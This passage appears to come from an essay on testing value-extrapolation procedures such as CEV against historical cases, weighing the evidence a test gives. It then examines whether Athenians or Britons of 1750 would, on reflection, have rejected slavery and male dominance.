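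A sound procedure should reject compulsory sterilization. Eugenicists treated "feeble-mindedness" as a single inherited trait and blamed heredity for much poverty and crime, so more accurate knowledge would have weakened their case. The procedure should also take into account the wishes of the people they wanted to sterilize. If it still endorses compulsory sterilization, the tester has reason to doubt its result on slavery too, because it may have arrived at abolition only by following the course history took.

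The tester should inspect the extrapolated values at several stages. Starting from the values of 1890, a procedure that predicts opinion would produce support for eugenics by 1920 but not by 1990, because most people had rejected eugenics by then. Napoleon's restoration of slavery provides another control. A procedure run on the values of the French in 1795, just after abolition, shouldn't produce support for restoring slavery at any stage.

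Control cases won't detect a procedure that has the designer's present values built in, because it would give the answers she expects, in favor of abolition and against eugenics. To detect it, she would need a case in which present opinion is wrong, and she doesn't know which cases those are. At best, she can check whether the procedure's conclusions ever differ from her own.

### How much a pass should change our minds

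The value of a pass depends on how often bad procedures pass. The calculation uses odds, which compare the probability that a procedure is good with the probability that it is bad:

odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a good procedure passes ÷ chance that a bad one passes)

Suppose, for illustration, that a good procedure returns abolition with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Nobody knows the real values. A pass then multiplies the odds that the procedure is good by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. A tester who initially thought good and bad equally likely should now be about 82 per cent confident that the procedure is good.

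Suppose that the designer tuned the bad procedure until it passed with probability 0.85. The factor falls to 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, so a pass raises the tester's confidence from 50 per cent to only 51.

Tuning a procedure this far takes little effort. If each bad design has an independent 20 per cent chance of returning abolition, a designer who tries eight or nine has about an 85 per cent chance of finding one that does, and a designer who tries a dozen has a 93 per cent chance. Yudkowsky warned that if a project took a dozen tries to define CEV, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

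A tester can learn more from a failure than from a pass. A good procedure fails with probability 0.1 and an untuned bad one with probability 0.8, so a failure divides the odds that the procedure is good by 8. A tester who was 50 per cent confident that it was good should drop to about 11 per cent.

The same arithmetic shows why control cases are useful. Suppose that a procedure that only predicts opinion returns abolition with probability 0.95 but avoids eugenics with probability only 0.1, while a good procedure does each with probability 0.9. Returning abolition is then slight evidence that the procedure is only a predictor, while avoiding eugenics multiplies by 9 the odds that it is a good one.

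Multiplying the results from several societies is valid only if the results are independent. With the original numbers, three independent passes would multiply the odds by 4.5³, or about 91, but Athens, London in 1750 and Boston in 1800 are not independent. Educated people in London and Boston read Greek and Roman authors, went to Christian churches and followed many of the same debates. If a bad procedure returns abolition from London because of some quirk in how it handles Christian ideas of mercy, it will probably do so from Boston as well.

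The later history of abolition doesn't supply independent cases either. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, the historian Christopher Brown argues that there was no enduring or successful moral campaign against slavery before the British movement of the 1700s. That movement then spread, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that many countries gave up the slave trade and slavery under British pressure. The many national bans may therefore be closer to a single moral discovery than to separate ones.

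Suppose a bad procedure that has passed once has a 0.8 chance of passing the next case from the same tradition, and a good one has a 0.95 chance. Each further pass then multiplies the odds that the procedure is good by only about 1.19, and three passes together multiply them by about 6.3 instead of 91. A tester would learn more by adding a society that had little contact with Europe, such as Song China or Aztec Mexico, than by adding another English-speaking city.

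## Whether Athenian views on slavery and women would survive reflection

Whether the Athenians would support abolition under an idealization procedure depends largely on how much their acceptance of slavery rested on false beliefs. Enough Greek writing survives for an informed guess, although men wrote nearly all of it and few of them discussed whether slavery was just.

### Aristotle's defence of slavery

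The best-known ancient defence of slavery is in the first book of Aristotle's *Politics*, which he wrote around 350 BC. Aristotle lived in Athens for decades but was never a citizen. He argues that a household needs living tools as well as lifeless ones, just as a ship's pilot needs a lookout as well as a rudder, and that slaves are living tools who belong entirely to their master. He then claims that some people are naturally suited to slavery. In his view, they can follow someone else's reasoning but cannot deliberate for themselves, so they are better off with a master, as tame animals are better off under human control.

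The argument combines factual premises, which more knowledge could correct, with evaluative ones, which it might leave alone.

| Premise | Type | Effect of better information |
|---|---|---|
| Households need living tools, because lifeless ones cannot work by themselves. | Factual | Roughly true in Aristotle's time, but technology could make it false |
| Some people can follow reasoning but cannot deliberate. | Factual | True of very few adults |
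| The people whom Greeks enslave are people of this kind. | Factual | False |
| When one party is superior in reason, it is better for both that the superior one rules. | Evaluative | Little |
| People who cannot deliberate are better off with a master. | Mainly evaluative | Weaker once one knows how masters treat slaves |
| If slavery benefits someone in this way, it is just to own him. | Evaluative | None |

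Aristotle hints at the claim about whom Greeks enslave more than he argues for it. He observes that Greeks dislike calling other Greeks slaves and keep the word for barbarians (non-Greeks), and he thinks they really mean the natural slave. But he needs the claim to justify slavery as Athens practised it. Williams (1993) notes in *Shame and Necessity* that most slaves there were non-Greeks, usually from the north and northeast.

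Accurate information about enslaved people would ruin the defence. Many of them had run their own lives until they were captured. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Aristotle would certainly have known that non-Greeks had built sophisticated civilizations. His own text also contains evidence that doesn't fit the defence. He mentions a man in Syracuse who earned money by teaching slaves their household duties, and he criticizes people who say that masters should only give slaves orders and never converse with them. Lowe (2019), in *Aristotle's Defense of Slavery*, argues that Aristotle mistook an effect of slavery for the slaves' nature. A slave who is punished for acting on his own initiative will learn not to show any, and a visitor might conclude that he has none.

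Aristotle's evaluative premises also support less than he wanted. A person who cannot deliberate might gain from deferring to someone else, but Church Life Journal's *Aristotle's Irredeemable Ableism* points out that he need not defer in everything. A guardian could manage his affairs without owning him, selling him or living off his work.

Aristotle admits that nature often fails to mark out natural slaves. He thinks nature aims to give slaves strong bodies for labour and free men upright ones suited to politics and war, but says "the opposite often happens". He adds that a soul's qualities are harder to see than a body's, and that good parents do not always have good children. A buyer at the slave market therefore had no reliable way to tell whether a captive was a natural slave, and Aristotle doesn't suggest one.

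Aristotle could have condemned most Athenian slavery by his own standards if he had learned that hardly anyone is a natural slave. He held that master and slave are friends with a common interest when their relation is natural, and that the reverse is true when it rests only on law and force. He would have had to conclude that nearly all the slavery around him rested on law and force. He might still have believed that superior people should rule inferior ones, and looked more carefully for natural slaves, among Greeks as well as foreigners. But he would have found too few to do the work that Athens relied on slaves to do.

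### The people Aristotle was answering

Aristotle wrote partly in reply to unnamed opponents of slavery. They held that only law makes one man a slave and another free, that the two don't differ by nature, and that slavery is unjust because it rests on force. He also mentions jurists who attacked the custom that captives in war belong to the victors, because they detested the idea that being stronger entitles one man to own another. Their objection was narrower, since someone could oppose enslaving captives without objecting to the ownership of people born to slaves.

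Alcidamas, an orator of the early fourth century BC and a pupil of the sophist Gorgias, seems to have shared the broader view. Ancient tradition attributes to his *Messenian Oration* the saying that God left everyone free and that nature has made no one a slave. Williams quotes some lines of verse with much the same point, that a slave has the same flesh as anyone else and only chance has enslaved his body.

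The saying shows that the idea was available in Greece, but not that Alcidamas wanted to free the slaves of Athens. His speech concerned the Messenians, a Greek people whom the Spartans had long held in subjection, and he may have wanted only their freedom. Still, no one could fairly accuse a designer of importing modern values if she gave the Athenians both his argument and Aristotle's reply.

### Slavery as a necessity

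Correcting Aristotle would not necessarily correct other Athenians, because few of them shared his theory. Williams argues that most Greeks considered slavery "not just, but necessary". They regarded enslavement as one of the worst things that could happen to someone. In the *Iliad*, Hector says that nothing about the fall of Troy troubles him as much as the thought of his wife working at another's loom. People who consider a punishment just believe the criminal has no real ground for complaint, and the Greeks did not think this about slaves. But they couldn't imagine their world without slavery. Calling it unjust would have implied that it ought to end, and few could see how it might.

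Part of his evidence is that surviving Greek literature contains very few discussions of whether slavery was just. But a society that found slavery too obviously right to discuss would also leave few such discussions. The way Greek poets wrote about captives is better evidence, because an audience that thought slavery just would have had less reason to pity Hector's wife.

Williams also explains why Aristotle could not justify slavery by necessity alone. If a city needs slaves and cities are natural, then it is natural for there to be slaves. But anyone who could live as a free person has to be forced into slavery, and in Aristotle's philosophy whatever requires force is contrary to nature. It would then be natural for somebody to be a slave, yet unnatural for each particular person. Williams compares this to omega-inconsistency in mathematics, in which a theory implies that some number has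 a property and also implies, of each number, that it doesn't. Aristotle escaped the problem by supposing that slavery was natural for some people. If an extrapolation showed him that there were no such people, he would face the problem again and would have to ask whether the city was worth the injustice.

An ordinary Athenian would not face this problem, because he never believed in natural slaves. He already knew that slaves were human, miserable and unlucky, so learning more about them might change little. But he had no reason to think that a city he would want to live in could exist without them. The procedure would therefore also have to give him a fact about workable alternatives.

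It isn't obvious that Athens could have done without slavery in 400 BC. Williams leaves open whether the Greek economy needed it. He claims only that, as things stood, the Greeks had no way to give it up and keep what they found worthwhile in their lives. If he is right, their belief that slavery was necessary was not an error, and a procedure that only removes errors would leave it in place.

Athenians had some evidence that they needed slaves less than they thought. The surviving building accounts for the Erechtheum, a temple on the Acropolis, give the status of 86 workmen: 24 citizens, 42 resident foreigners and 20 slaves. Those on a daily wage all earned the same, so Athens could evidently get skilled work from free men for what it paid for a slave's. Aristotle conceded later in the *Politics* that farms could do without slaves too, though he thought slaves were best. Slaves did most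 of the mining and all of the domestic service, so those would have been harder to change.

Aristotle wrote that master craftsmen would not need servants, and masters would not need slaves, if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, like the legendary moving statues of Daedalus. The engineers in the historical test have a very capable AI, which could presumably do such work. To replace household slaves, it would also have to wait on people, because Aristotle compared them to garments or beds, which people use but which make nothing.

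An AI built today might likewise remove the need for practices that people now consider unavoidable. Williams thought that such practices exist and that we regard them much as the Greeks regarded slavery. In his view, we can see that society treats some people brutally, often only because of bad luck, but we hesitate to call the arrangements unjust, partly because we have watched supposed alternatives become corrupt and collapse.

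If the procedure corrected the Athenians' beliefs about slaves but gave them no information about alternatives to slavery, it would probably make them kinder masters. The Stoics are a rough precedent. According to *Virtue & Slavery* (2013), a blog post on a chapter by the philosopher Julia Annas, they held that slavery was always unjust, because slaves are rational and can become virtuous. They could not advocate abolition, given how ancient society worked, but they told owners to treat their slaves with respect. Williams has a lower opinion of the later Stoics. He quotes Seneca's claim that a master owns only the slave's body because the soul cannot be sold, and calls it one of the more repulsive expressions of their attitude. A reflective Athenian might find Seneca's view comfortable, and it is hard to say what fact would correct it.

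Williams thinks that once people ask whether slavery is just, it is quite hard for them not to see it as unjust. He also thinks the Greeks already had the ideas they needed to reach this conclusion, since they knew that slavery was arbitrary and rested on force. If so, a procedure could lead them to it without giving them any new values. But they might judge slavery unjust and still want to keep it. Even with self-moving looms, an owner who enjoys having people under his command would want slaves, and the coherent slaveholder would keep his even if he had no use for their work.

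### Whether the Athenians could have known better

Philosophers have argued about whether the Greeks could have seen that slavery was wrong. They mostly want to know whether the Greeks deserve blame, but their answers also affect what an idealization procedure would have to do. Michael Slote argued in 1982 that the Greeks could not have seen it. Michele Moody-Adams, quoted in Botting's *Inabilities, Excuses and Exemptions* (2015), summarizes Slote as attributing the Greeks' ignorance partly to their culture and partly to "personal limitations".

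Moody-Adams replied in 1994 that slave-owners chose not to know, which she called affected ignorance. An example is a mother who never asks how her son can afford the expensive gifts he gives her. She argued that no culture can take away its members' ability to question a practice, because anyone who has learned to speak can negate any statement, including "slavery is right". Neil Levy objected that being able to imagine a world without slavery does not give someone a reason to take the idea seriously.

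Aristotle is a difficult case for Moody-Adams. Benson (2001), in *Culture and Responsibility*, points out that Aristotle had every incentive not to examine slavery, yet he examined it, considered the objections and still got it wrong. Benson thinks it at least as likely that Aristotle was unable to see the truth as that he avoided it. Slavery also made the evidence harder to see, since an aristocrat who never worked beside slaves had little chance to learn what they could do. But the citizens who built the Erechtheum did work beside slaves, and as far as we know they didn't become abolitionists, which suggests that ignorance of slaves' abilities was not the main obstacle for them.

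Benson also considers a slave who believes that slavery is legitimate. Even if the slave could picture a world without it, he would have no reason to investigate unless he could think of slavery as an institution that people might decide to change, not as a fact of nature. A procedure might have to teach the free citizens to think of it this way too.

If the Athenians only lacked evidence, an idealization procedure could supply it. Botting describes a proposal by another philosopher, Isaacs, that would work almost like an extrapolation. Isaacs would talk with people who are blind to a wrong in their culture, show them the evidence, and blame them for their ignorance only if they then ignored it.

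If the Athenians didn't want to know, evidence might not change their minds. CEV can add a fact to the model of a slave-owner's mind even if he would never have looked for it, but he could still explain the fact away. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* argues that even widespread moral ignorance often results from vice. If so, a procedure that corrected a slave-owner's beliefs but not his greed might have to correct his beliefs again. El Nabolsy (2019), in *Aristotle on Natural Slavery*, reads Aristotle's theory as ideology that can't be understood apart from the economy of the time. If El Nabolsy is right, refuting the theory would not stop slave-owners from wanting another one.

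### Whether a better character would have helped

Perhaps the procedure should improve the Athenians' characters as well as their beliefs. Some philosophers propose moral enhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical methods to make people, for example, more sympathetic or fair-minded. Enhancement is an idealization procedure if we judge what people should value by what they would value after it. Pleasants (2018), in *Would Aristotle Have Seen the Wrongness of Slavery...?*, asks whether enhancement would have changed Aristotle's mind, and more generally whether it could bring about large moral changes.

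Pleasants argues that people who want to improve character, whether through enhancement or more traditional methods, misunderstand how an individual's psychology relates to wrongs that are part of a society's structure. He thinks ancient and modern people have about the same moral capacities, and that people who condemn racism and sexism today don't have a better moral psychology than their racist and sexist predecessors. He cites the historian Thomas Haskell, who wrote that before the eighteenth century practically nobody, however compassionate or scrupulous, thought slavery was an intolerable evil.

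Haskell's observation works as a rough natural experiment. Many people in antiquity must have been much kinder than average. If the Athenians accepted slavery because they lacked kindness, these people should have turned against it, but very few seem to have done so. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius reports that Aristotle's will arranged for several of his slaves to go free, so Aristotle could be generous to particular slaves without doubting the institution. Making him kinder might only have led him to free more of them.

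The experiment is limited, though, because kind people in antiquity presumably believed, like everyone else, that slavery was necessary. Their example suggests that kindness doesn't lead to abolition while people hold that belief, but not that kindness would make no difference after they gave it up. An idealization procedure could make people kinder and change that belief at the same time. Pleasants's argument is a better objection to improving Athenians one at a time than to a version of CEV that simulates a whole city as its members learn to live without slaves.

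Pleasants also discusses people who recognize a moral problem but do little about it, such as rich egalitarians. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who wrote a book about them, admitted that he was one and that he gave away only a small fraction of his income. An Athenian might likewise decide that slavery was unjust and still keep his slaves. This weakness matters less for CEV, because the AI acts in his place. A man who can't bring himself to free his cook might still want a machine to end slavery for everyone, especially if the machine could do the cook's work.

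### Women

The Greeks saw enslavement as bad luck that could happen to anyone, but according to Williams they did not usually think of being a woman this way. Most assumed that nature had designed women for their role. Aristotle's theory that nature intended some people to be slaves was therefore unusual, but his similar claim that nature intended women to obey was common opinion.

Aristotle gives little argument for his claim that a slave has no capacity to deliberate, while a woman has it but "without authority". He may mean that a woman's reason fails to control her feelings, a factual claim that evidence could refute. Or he may mean that nobody has to do as she says, which was true in Athens but doesn't justify keeping things that way.

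In the fifth book of the *Republic*, Plato had already argued that his ideal city should not bar women from any role because of their sex, including that of Guardian, the class from which its rulers come. Williams thinks Plato probably believed that women had little talent for ruling or mathematics, but Plato insisted that roles should depend on talent, not sex.

Aristotle rejected the view, which he attributed to Socrates, that a virtue such as courage is the same in men and women. He said that a man shows courage by commanding and a woman by obeying. He also regarded the family as a natural institution with a fixed place for women, whereas Plato wanted to abolish it among the Guardians. Williams thinks this explains why Plato's argument made so little impression on Aristotle, because on that view nature has given women the household to look after, and their talent for other work doesn't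 matter.

Aristotle nevertheless held a principle that a procedure could use in women's favour. He wrote that citizens of a constitutional state take turns at ruling because their natures are equal, and he made an exception for husband and wife because he thought the inequality between them was permanent. If he learned that women deliberate as well as men, he would lose his reason for the exception. A procedure could also draw on complaints familiar to Greek audiences. In the *Odyssey*, the goddess Calypso protests that gods sleep with mortal women but resent goddesses who sleep with mortal men. A woman in a fragment of Sophocles says that women are nothing and that their families sell them into marriage, and Euripides' Medea raises a series of objections.

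Plato's principle would not by itself lead to equal rights. His Guardians rule whether or not the other citizens agree, so a woman without exceptional talent would have no more say than most men. But Athenian democracy gave equal votes to men of very unequal talent. Combining that democratic rule with Plato's claim that sex is irrelevant would give women the vote. As far as we know, no Greek seriously proposed this, although Aristophanes wrote a comedy in which women take over the assembly.

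Evidence about women's abilities would have been harder to find than evidence about slaves'. An Athenian could meet freed slaves who ran businesses, or captives who had once governed their own households. But respectable women spent most of their lives at home, and few Athenians had seen what an educated woman could do in public office. Benson's point about hidden evidence applies even more strongly to women, because CEV would have to work out how they would do in a kind of city that had never existed.

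Better biology would not settle the matter either. Aristotle thought a female was an imperfect male that had received too little heat in the womb, and an idealization procedure could easily correct that belief. But Williams warns that people can change their beliefs about nature and still assume that nature assigns social roles. He thought modern prejudice about women was largely the same as ancient prejudice. *Necessary Identities* (Fussi and Giannoni, 2023) discusses the philosopher Margaret Walker, who developed Williams's account by examining how unseen social power makes some identities look unchangeable. The facts most likely to help an Athenian might therefore be about how his own city raised its daughters.

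### Which changes need more than corrected facts

Reflective Athenians would almost certainly give up the theory of natural slavery, if they held it, since honest conversations with a few slaves would refute it. They would probably also treat their slaves better, as the Stoics recommended using only what other people of their time knew.

Abolition is less certain. Most Athenians would probably come to support it if they had an AI to do the work, because they already pitied the enslaved and knew that luck had kept them free. Without an alternative they believed in, they would probably go on calling slavery a misfortune. Owners who valued command for its own sake might oppose abolition in either case. Whether they prevailed would depend partly on whether the procedure also counted what the slaves wanted.

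Athenians would plausibly open public offices to unusually able women, since Plato proposed it with no better information than his contemporaries had. Giving women equal votes would require both good evidence about their abilities and a willingness to share an equality that citizens had kept for themselves. The authority of husbands might last longest, because a husband who liked being obeyed would want to keep it even after corrected facts had removed Aristotle's justification for it.

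## Whether the beliefs of 1750 already led to abolition and equal rights

Britain and its colonies in 1750 are an easier case than Athens. The Greeks left only a few lines against slavery, but by 1750 several people had written full arguments against it from premises that most of their neighbours accepted. Since these arguments already existed, an idealization procedure would have to determine whether people who gave them a full hearing would accept them and give them more weight than the money slavery brought in.

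### What a reader could find

In the *Germantown Protest* (1688), Gerret Hendricks, Francis Daniel Pastorius and two other Quakers in Pennsylvania objected to English Quakers owning slaves. They pointed out that travellers at sea dreaded meeting a Turkish ship, because its crew might sell them as slaves, and said that Christians who bought Africans were doing the same thing with less excuse. They argued that people should treat others as they want to be treated, "making no difference of what generation, descent, or color they are", and that anyone who buys a stolen man is as bad as the thief. They also asked whether slaves had as much right to fight for their freedom as masters had to keep them enslaved. The Quakers' governing body in Philadelphia declined to comment, and nobody printed the protest until the nineteenth century, so few people in 1750 had read it. But it shows that ordinary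 believers could reach a case against slavery from the golden rule and a law against theft.

A reader could more easily have found Benjamin Lay's *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates* (1737), which Benjamin Franklin printed. Lay, who had seen slavery in Barbados, asked how Quakers could refuse to carry weapons and then pay high prices for prisoners of war, since their money rewarded the fighting. He had also sailed with four men who had been slaves in Turkey for 17 years, and he judged from their stories that Christians treated their slaves worse.

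Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), which appeared in English in 1750, made arguments against slavery that relied less on religion. In Book 15, he rejected the three grounds on which Roman lawyers had justified slavery. The first was that a captor could enslave a prisoner because he could have killed him. Montesquieu replied that killing in war is lawful only when it is necessary, and a captor who spares someone shows that it wasn't. The second was that a free man could sell himself. Montesquieu replied that the buyer pays nothing, because a slave's possessions belong to his master. The third was that the children of slaves were slaves, which he said fails if nobody had the right to enslave the parents.

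Montesquieu left slave-owners a loophole, though. He wrote that slavery was easier to reconcile with reason in countries so hot that people would work only if they feared punishment. He then wondered whether any such country existed, and admitted that he didn't know whether this doubt came from his understanding or his heart. The later chapters propose rules for treating slaves decently.

John Woolman, a Quaker from New Jersey, had drafted another attack on slavery in 1746 but did not publish it until 1754. Kaharas, in *Some Considerations*, writes that no earlier antislavery essay by a Quaker had circulated so widely. Woolman asked readers who looked down on Africans to imagine that their own families had spent generations in servitude without education, and to consider whether they would have turned out any better.

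The trustees who ran Georgia from London banned slavery there in 1735, mainly because they wanted hard-working small farmers who could defend the border with Spanish Florida. Some Scottish settlers defended the ban on moral grounds in 1739, but other settlers complained that they could not compete with the slave plantations of South Carolina. The trustees gave way, and slavery became legal at the beginning of 1751.

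Defenders of slavery had many arguments too. The Bible says that Abraham owned servants, that the Israelites could buy slaves from neighbouring peoples, and that servants should obey their masters. Some people thought that Noah's curse on the family of his son Ham condemned Africans to slavery, a view Woolman rejected in the second part of *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes* (1762). The preacher George Whitefield, who wanted slavery in Georgia, cited Abraham and added that hot countries could not be farmed without Africans. In 1745 the economic writer Malachy Postlethwayt called the African trade the "great pillar and support" of Britain's trade with its plantations. The philosopher David Hume wrote in a 1753 footnote that he suspected black people were naturally inferior to white people. Lay imagined slave-owners giving the simpler defence that they enjoyed owning slaves, as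 their fathers had.

### A Bristol merchant

A hypothetical Bristol merchant owns shares in several slaving voyages. He is an Anglican who gives generously to charity, and he has never seen Africa or the Caribbean. He regards the slave trade as lawful, risky and good for his country.

Under CEV's "knew more" clause, the merchant would learn what the slave ships were like. About one in seven Africans forced onto Atlantic slave ships died at sea. The merchant knows roughly how many die on his own voyages, because he allows for the deaths when he estimates his profits, but he has little idea what it is like to lie chained below deck. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, says that the later campaign against the trade made visible "what everybody knew but didn't want to think about". The campaign's best-known picture showed 454 people packed into the hold of the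 *Brookes*, and the campaigner Thomas Clarkson wrote that it seemed to horrify everyone who saw it. It would probably horrify the merchant too, but he might only support a limit on the number of captives per ship, like the one Parliament passed in 1788.

He would also learn that raiders and kidnappers had seized many of the captives being sold, partly to meet European demand. If he thinks the captives were prisoners from just wars, he would then lose an excuse for slavery that he may need.

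Facts about African abilities might make less difference. His captains bargain with African merchants and sell to them on credit, so he can hardly think that all Africans are stupid. And someone can know exactly what slavery is like and still approve of it. Brown told Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, about princes from what is now Nigeria who traded slaves until they were themselves captured and shipped to the Americas. They eventually returned home by way of England and went back to selling people, apparently having concluded only that princes should not be enslaved.

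The economic facts could even count against abolition. British slavery remained profitable into the nineteenth century. Montesquieu argued that free workers could do the hardest jobs, and cited Hungarian mines that produced more than richer Turkish mines worked by slaves. But slave-owners predicted that free labour would fail on Caribbean plantations, and Brown thinks they were largely right. He knows of no slave-owners in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had stopped paying. Under a fair procedure, the merchant would have to learn that he could keep making money from slaves for the rest of his life.

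If he "thought faster", he would have time to notice that his principles conflict. Like many Englishmen, he believes that men are naturally free and that nobody may take their property, yet he owns slaves. Even John Locke, who had made the idea of natural liberty famous, once owned shares in the Royal African Company, which traded in slaves.

The merchant could resolve the conflict by deciding that nobody can own a person. A chapter that appears in only some editions of Montesquieu would encourage him to do so. In it, Montesquieu observes that people who want slavery in their own country would never agree to draw lots for who would be free and who enslaved.

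He could also resolve it in favour of property. Owners regarded emancipation as confiscation, and when Parliament freed the slaves in 1833, it paid the owners £20 million and the slaves nothing. Or he could say that only Englishmen are entitled to liberty, but because he calls liberty natural, he would need a relevant natural difference between Englishmen and Africans. If he still believed, as Hume suspected, that Africans were naturally inferior to whites, he would think he had found one. Longer reflection is therefore more likely to lead to abolition if the procedure has already corrected his beliefs about Africans.

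Brown doubts that belief in natural rights by itself leads to abolition, because Europeans held it for centuries without applying it to enslaved Africans. This is good evidence that people can live with the contradiction, but weaker evidence of what they would conclude if they had to resolve it, because few of them tried.

The effect of "were more the people we wished we were" depends on whom the merchant admires. In Bristol he would very likely admire Edward Colston, who had helped run the Royal African Company and given a fortune to schools and almshouses. If he became more like Colston, he would give more to the poor of Bristol and continue to trade in slaves.

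Christian charity is a more demanding ideal, since it requires him to love his neighbour, who may be African. But the merchant also admires obedience. He thinks wives, apprentices, sailors and servants should do as they are told, and that a good master looks after them. If he became a better person by this standard, he might want slaves to have chapels, family life and protection from cruel overseers. The Catholic Church took roughly this approach in Spanish and Portuguese America. According to Brown, it encouraged masters to be humane and in most places let slaves marry in church, while the Jesuits were the largest corporate slaveholders in the Americas.

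The merchant also lacks an ideal that became common in Britain in the 1780s, when many people came to see opposing slavery as a sign of virtue. In 1750 he could wish to be kinder or more devout, but hardly anyone outside a few Quaker meetings wished to be an opponent of slavery. A Quaker merchant's values would give him more reason to oppose it, because his sect valued peace, simplicity and humility, and slavery involved violence, wealth and power over others. Even so, the Quakers did not make slave-owning grounds for expulsion until the 1760s and 1770s.

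These changes would probably turn the merchant against the slave trade, because kidnapping and the deaths at sea are hard to reconcile with anything he admires. He might still accept slavery itself if he thought masters could be kind. Applying the clause "had grown up farther together" could change his mind about slavery too, particularly if he grew up with the enslaved majority in Jamaica as well as with other merchants.

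### If more knowledge ends belief in scripture

The merchant believes that the Bible is the word of God. If knowing more ended this belief, he could no longer defend slavery by citing Abraham or Noah's curse. But he would also lose much of the case against slavery. Lay argued that God had made Africans in his own image and would punish those who enslaved them. The Quakers at Germantown asked slave-owners to show that Christians had any right to own people. That question would matter much less to the merchant if he were no longer a Christian.

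Losing his faith could make the merchant more comfortable with slavery. Defenders of slavery argued from the Bible that God permits it, and opponents argued that God forbids it, so he would lose a reason on each side. But he doesn't need God's permission to own slaves unless he has some other reason not to, and the belief that God forbids slavery may have been his main reason to stop.

However, some of the religious arguments work without God. An atheist can hate the thought of being sold into slavery in Algiers and see that an African feels the same about slavery in Jamaica. Montesquieu's objections to the Roman lawyers don't rely on scripture either. But religious doubt doesn't reliably lead to abolitionism. Hume, a religious sceptic, condemned ancient slavery for its cruelty in 1752, and a year later he published a footnote saying he suspected that black people were naturally inferior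 to whites.

CEV's clauses might also conflict. Knowing more could weaken the merchant's faith, while becoming the person he wishes he were could strengthen it, since he regrets not being more devout. A designer would have to decide which change counts for more, and that choice could affect the result.

If the merchant keeps his faith, he still has to interpret the Bible. Brown acknowledges that the first antislavery movements appealed to the Gospel, but points out that Christians had defended slavery for some 1,500 years and had created it in the Americas. If there is a God who condemns slavery, and the merchant knew everything relevant, he would know this and need no further argument. Otherwise, he has to choose between passages that seem to conflict, and his view of slavery may influence the choice.

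A designer who doesn't want to decide whether Christianity is true could run the extrapolation twice, once with the merchant's faith and once without it. If he rejected slavery both times, she would not need to decide. If he rejected it only as a believer, or only as an atheist, she should report that the result depends on religion.

### Women and the rights of husbands

In the 1706 preface to her book on marriage, the English writer Mary Astell asked why all women are born slaves if all men are born free. Under English law, a husband controlled most of his wife's property and had wide authority over her. Astell's question relies on the same principle as the argument against slavery, and the merchant could have read her preface in Bristol.

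Astell thought wives should obey their husbands rather than be their equals. In her view, a woman who married had chosen a master, so she should choose very carefully or stay single. Astell was a conservative who believed in obeying kings, and she was mocking people who claimed a right to resist a tyrannical king but expected wives to obey a tyrannical husband. Her readers could make their views consistent by giving women more freedom or by admitting that men had less freedom than they claimed.

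The merchant would be reluctant to give up his own liberty, so the question might lead him further than it led Astell. It would also help him to learn that widows ran businesses in Bristol, that Quaker women preached and travelled as ministers, and that in 1739 a pamphleteer who called herself Sophia had argued that women were fit for learning and public office. But he could accept all this and still think a household needs one head, as he thinks a ship needs one captain. He might then give widows with property the vote long before he gave it to wives.

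The result may also depend on which question the merchant considers first. Brown argues that the nineteenth-century women's rights movement grew directly out of the campaign against slavery, although he thinks women would have sought greater equality without it. If the merchant had already decided that nobody may own another person, he would find it harder to justify a husband's control of his wife's earnings. If he began with marriage, he might defend the husband's authority and then use the same reasoning to defend the slave-owner's.

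### Freedom without equality

Many people who reject slavery do not support equal citizenship. Brown says none of the British abolitionists thought freed slaves should be fully equal and able to do whatever they wanted. Nearly all of the abolitionists expected freed people to keep working much as before, and they took little interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves. Almost every European believed in some form of racial inferiority.

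The merchant could stop at the same point without contradicting himself. Most Englishmen could not vote in 1750 because they owned too little property. He could free a slave, give him the legal position of a poor English labourer and think he had treated him fairly. The *Germantown Protest* rejects distinctions of colour, but that rule would give the freed man only the labourer's few rights.

To go further, the merchant would have to give up his belief in rank at home as well as overseas. The Levellers, a radical movement of the 1640s, had already argued that even the poorest man should live only under a government to which he had consented. Someone who rejects slavery because people are naturally free will find this argument hard to answer, but someone who rejects it because slave-owners are cruel can easily answer by asking for kinder employers. Two extrapolations from the beliefs of 1750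 could therefore both lead to abolition but differ on equal citizenship, depending on the reason for rejecting slavery.

### Whether abolition was an accident

The organized campaign for abolition began in the 1780s. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown argued that it arose from unusual circumstances and might not have happened without them. He told Wiblin that his knowledge of the eighteenth century leaves him unconvinced that the world of 1750 was heading toward abolition by 1850.

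In Brown's account, the American Revolution made slavery a political issue. When American colonists claimed natural rights against Parliament, the Quaker writer Anthony Benezet asked about the natural rights of their slaves. British writers called the colonists hypocrites, and the colonists blamed British merchants for bringing the slaves. Neither side was trying to free anyone, but by blaming each other they treated slavery as something people had chosen and could be ashamed of, when before it had seemed to be how the world worked. Britain's defeat then led some of its elite to ask what was wrong with the empire, and Clarkson and others turned these doubts into a national movement.

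In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill relied on Brown's research to argue that slavery could still be legal and widespread today. He rejected the theory that Britain gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable. In the years before abolition, British colonies produced more sugar than the rest of the world combined, and the price of sugar in Britain rose by about half when slavery ended. In *Value evolution*, Goetz had given a similar economic explanation for the United States, that farm machinery was about to make slaves uneconomical. A commenter pointed out that cotton picking wasn't widely mechanized until the mid-twentieth century.

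The historian Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Brown and MacAskill mean different things by contingency. Brown stresses the unusual moment after the American war, while MacAskill stresses activists' choices. Wyman-McCarthy also notes that researchers since *Moral Capital* have paid more attention to the variety of black and white people who opposed slavery, and suggests thinking of antislavery as several overlapping movements. If there were several, the failure of one might have mattered less.

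In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill overstates the importance of moral campaigners and understates that of political violence. He complains that MacAskill's book doesn't mention Toussaint Louverture, a leader of the Haitian Revolution, or Abraham Lincoln. MacAskill had said that a full history would have to cover resistance by enslaved people, but that he was concentrating on what was hardest to explain, why people who benefited from slavery attacked it. This focus is reasonable for explaining the British campaign, but it may make the end of slavery look more accidental than it was, because enslaved people had reasons to rebel whether or not anyone in London campaigned for them.

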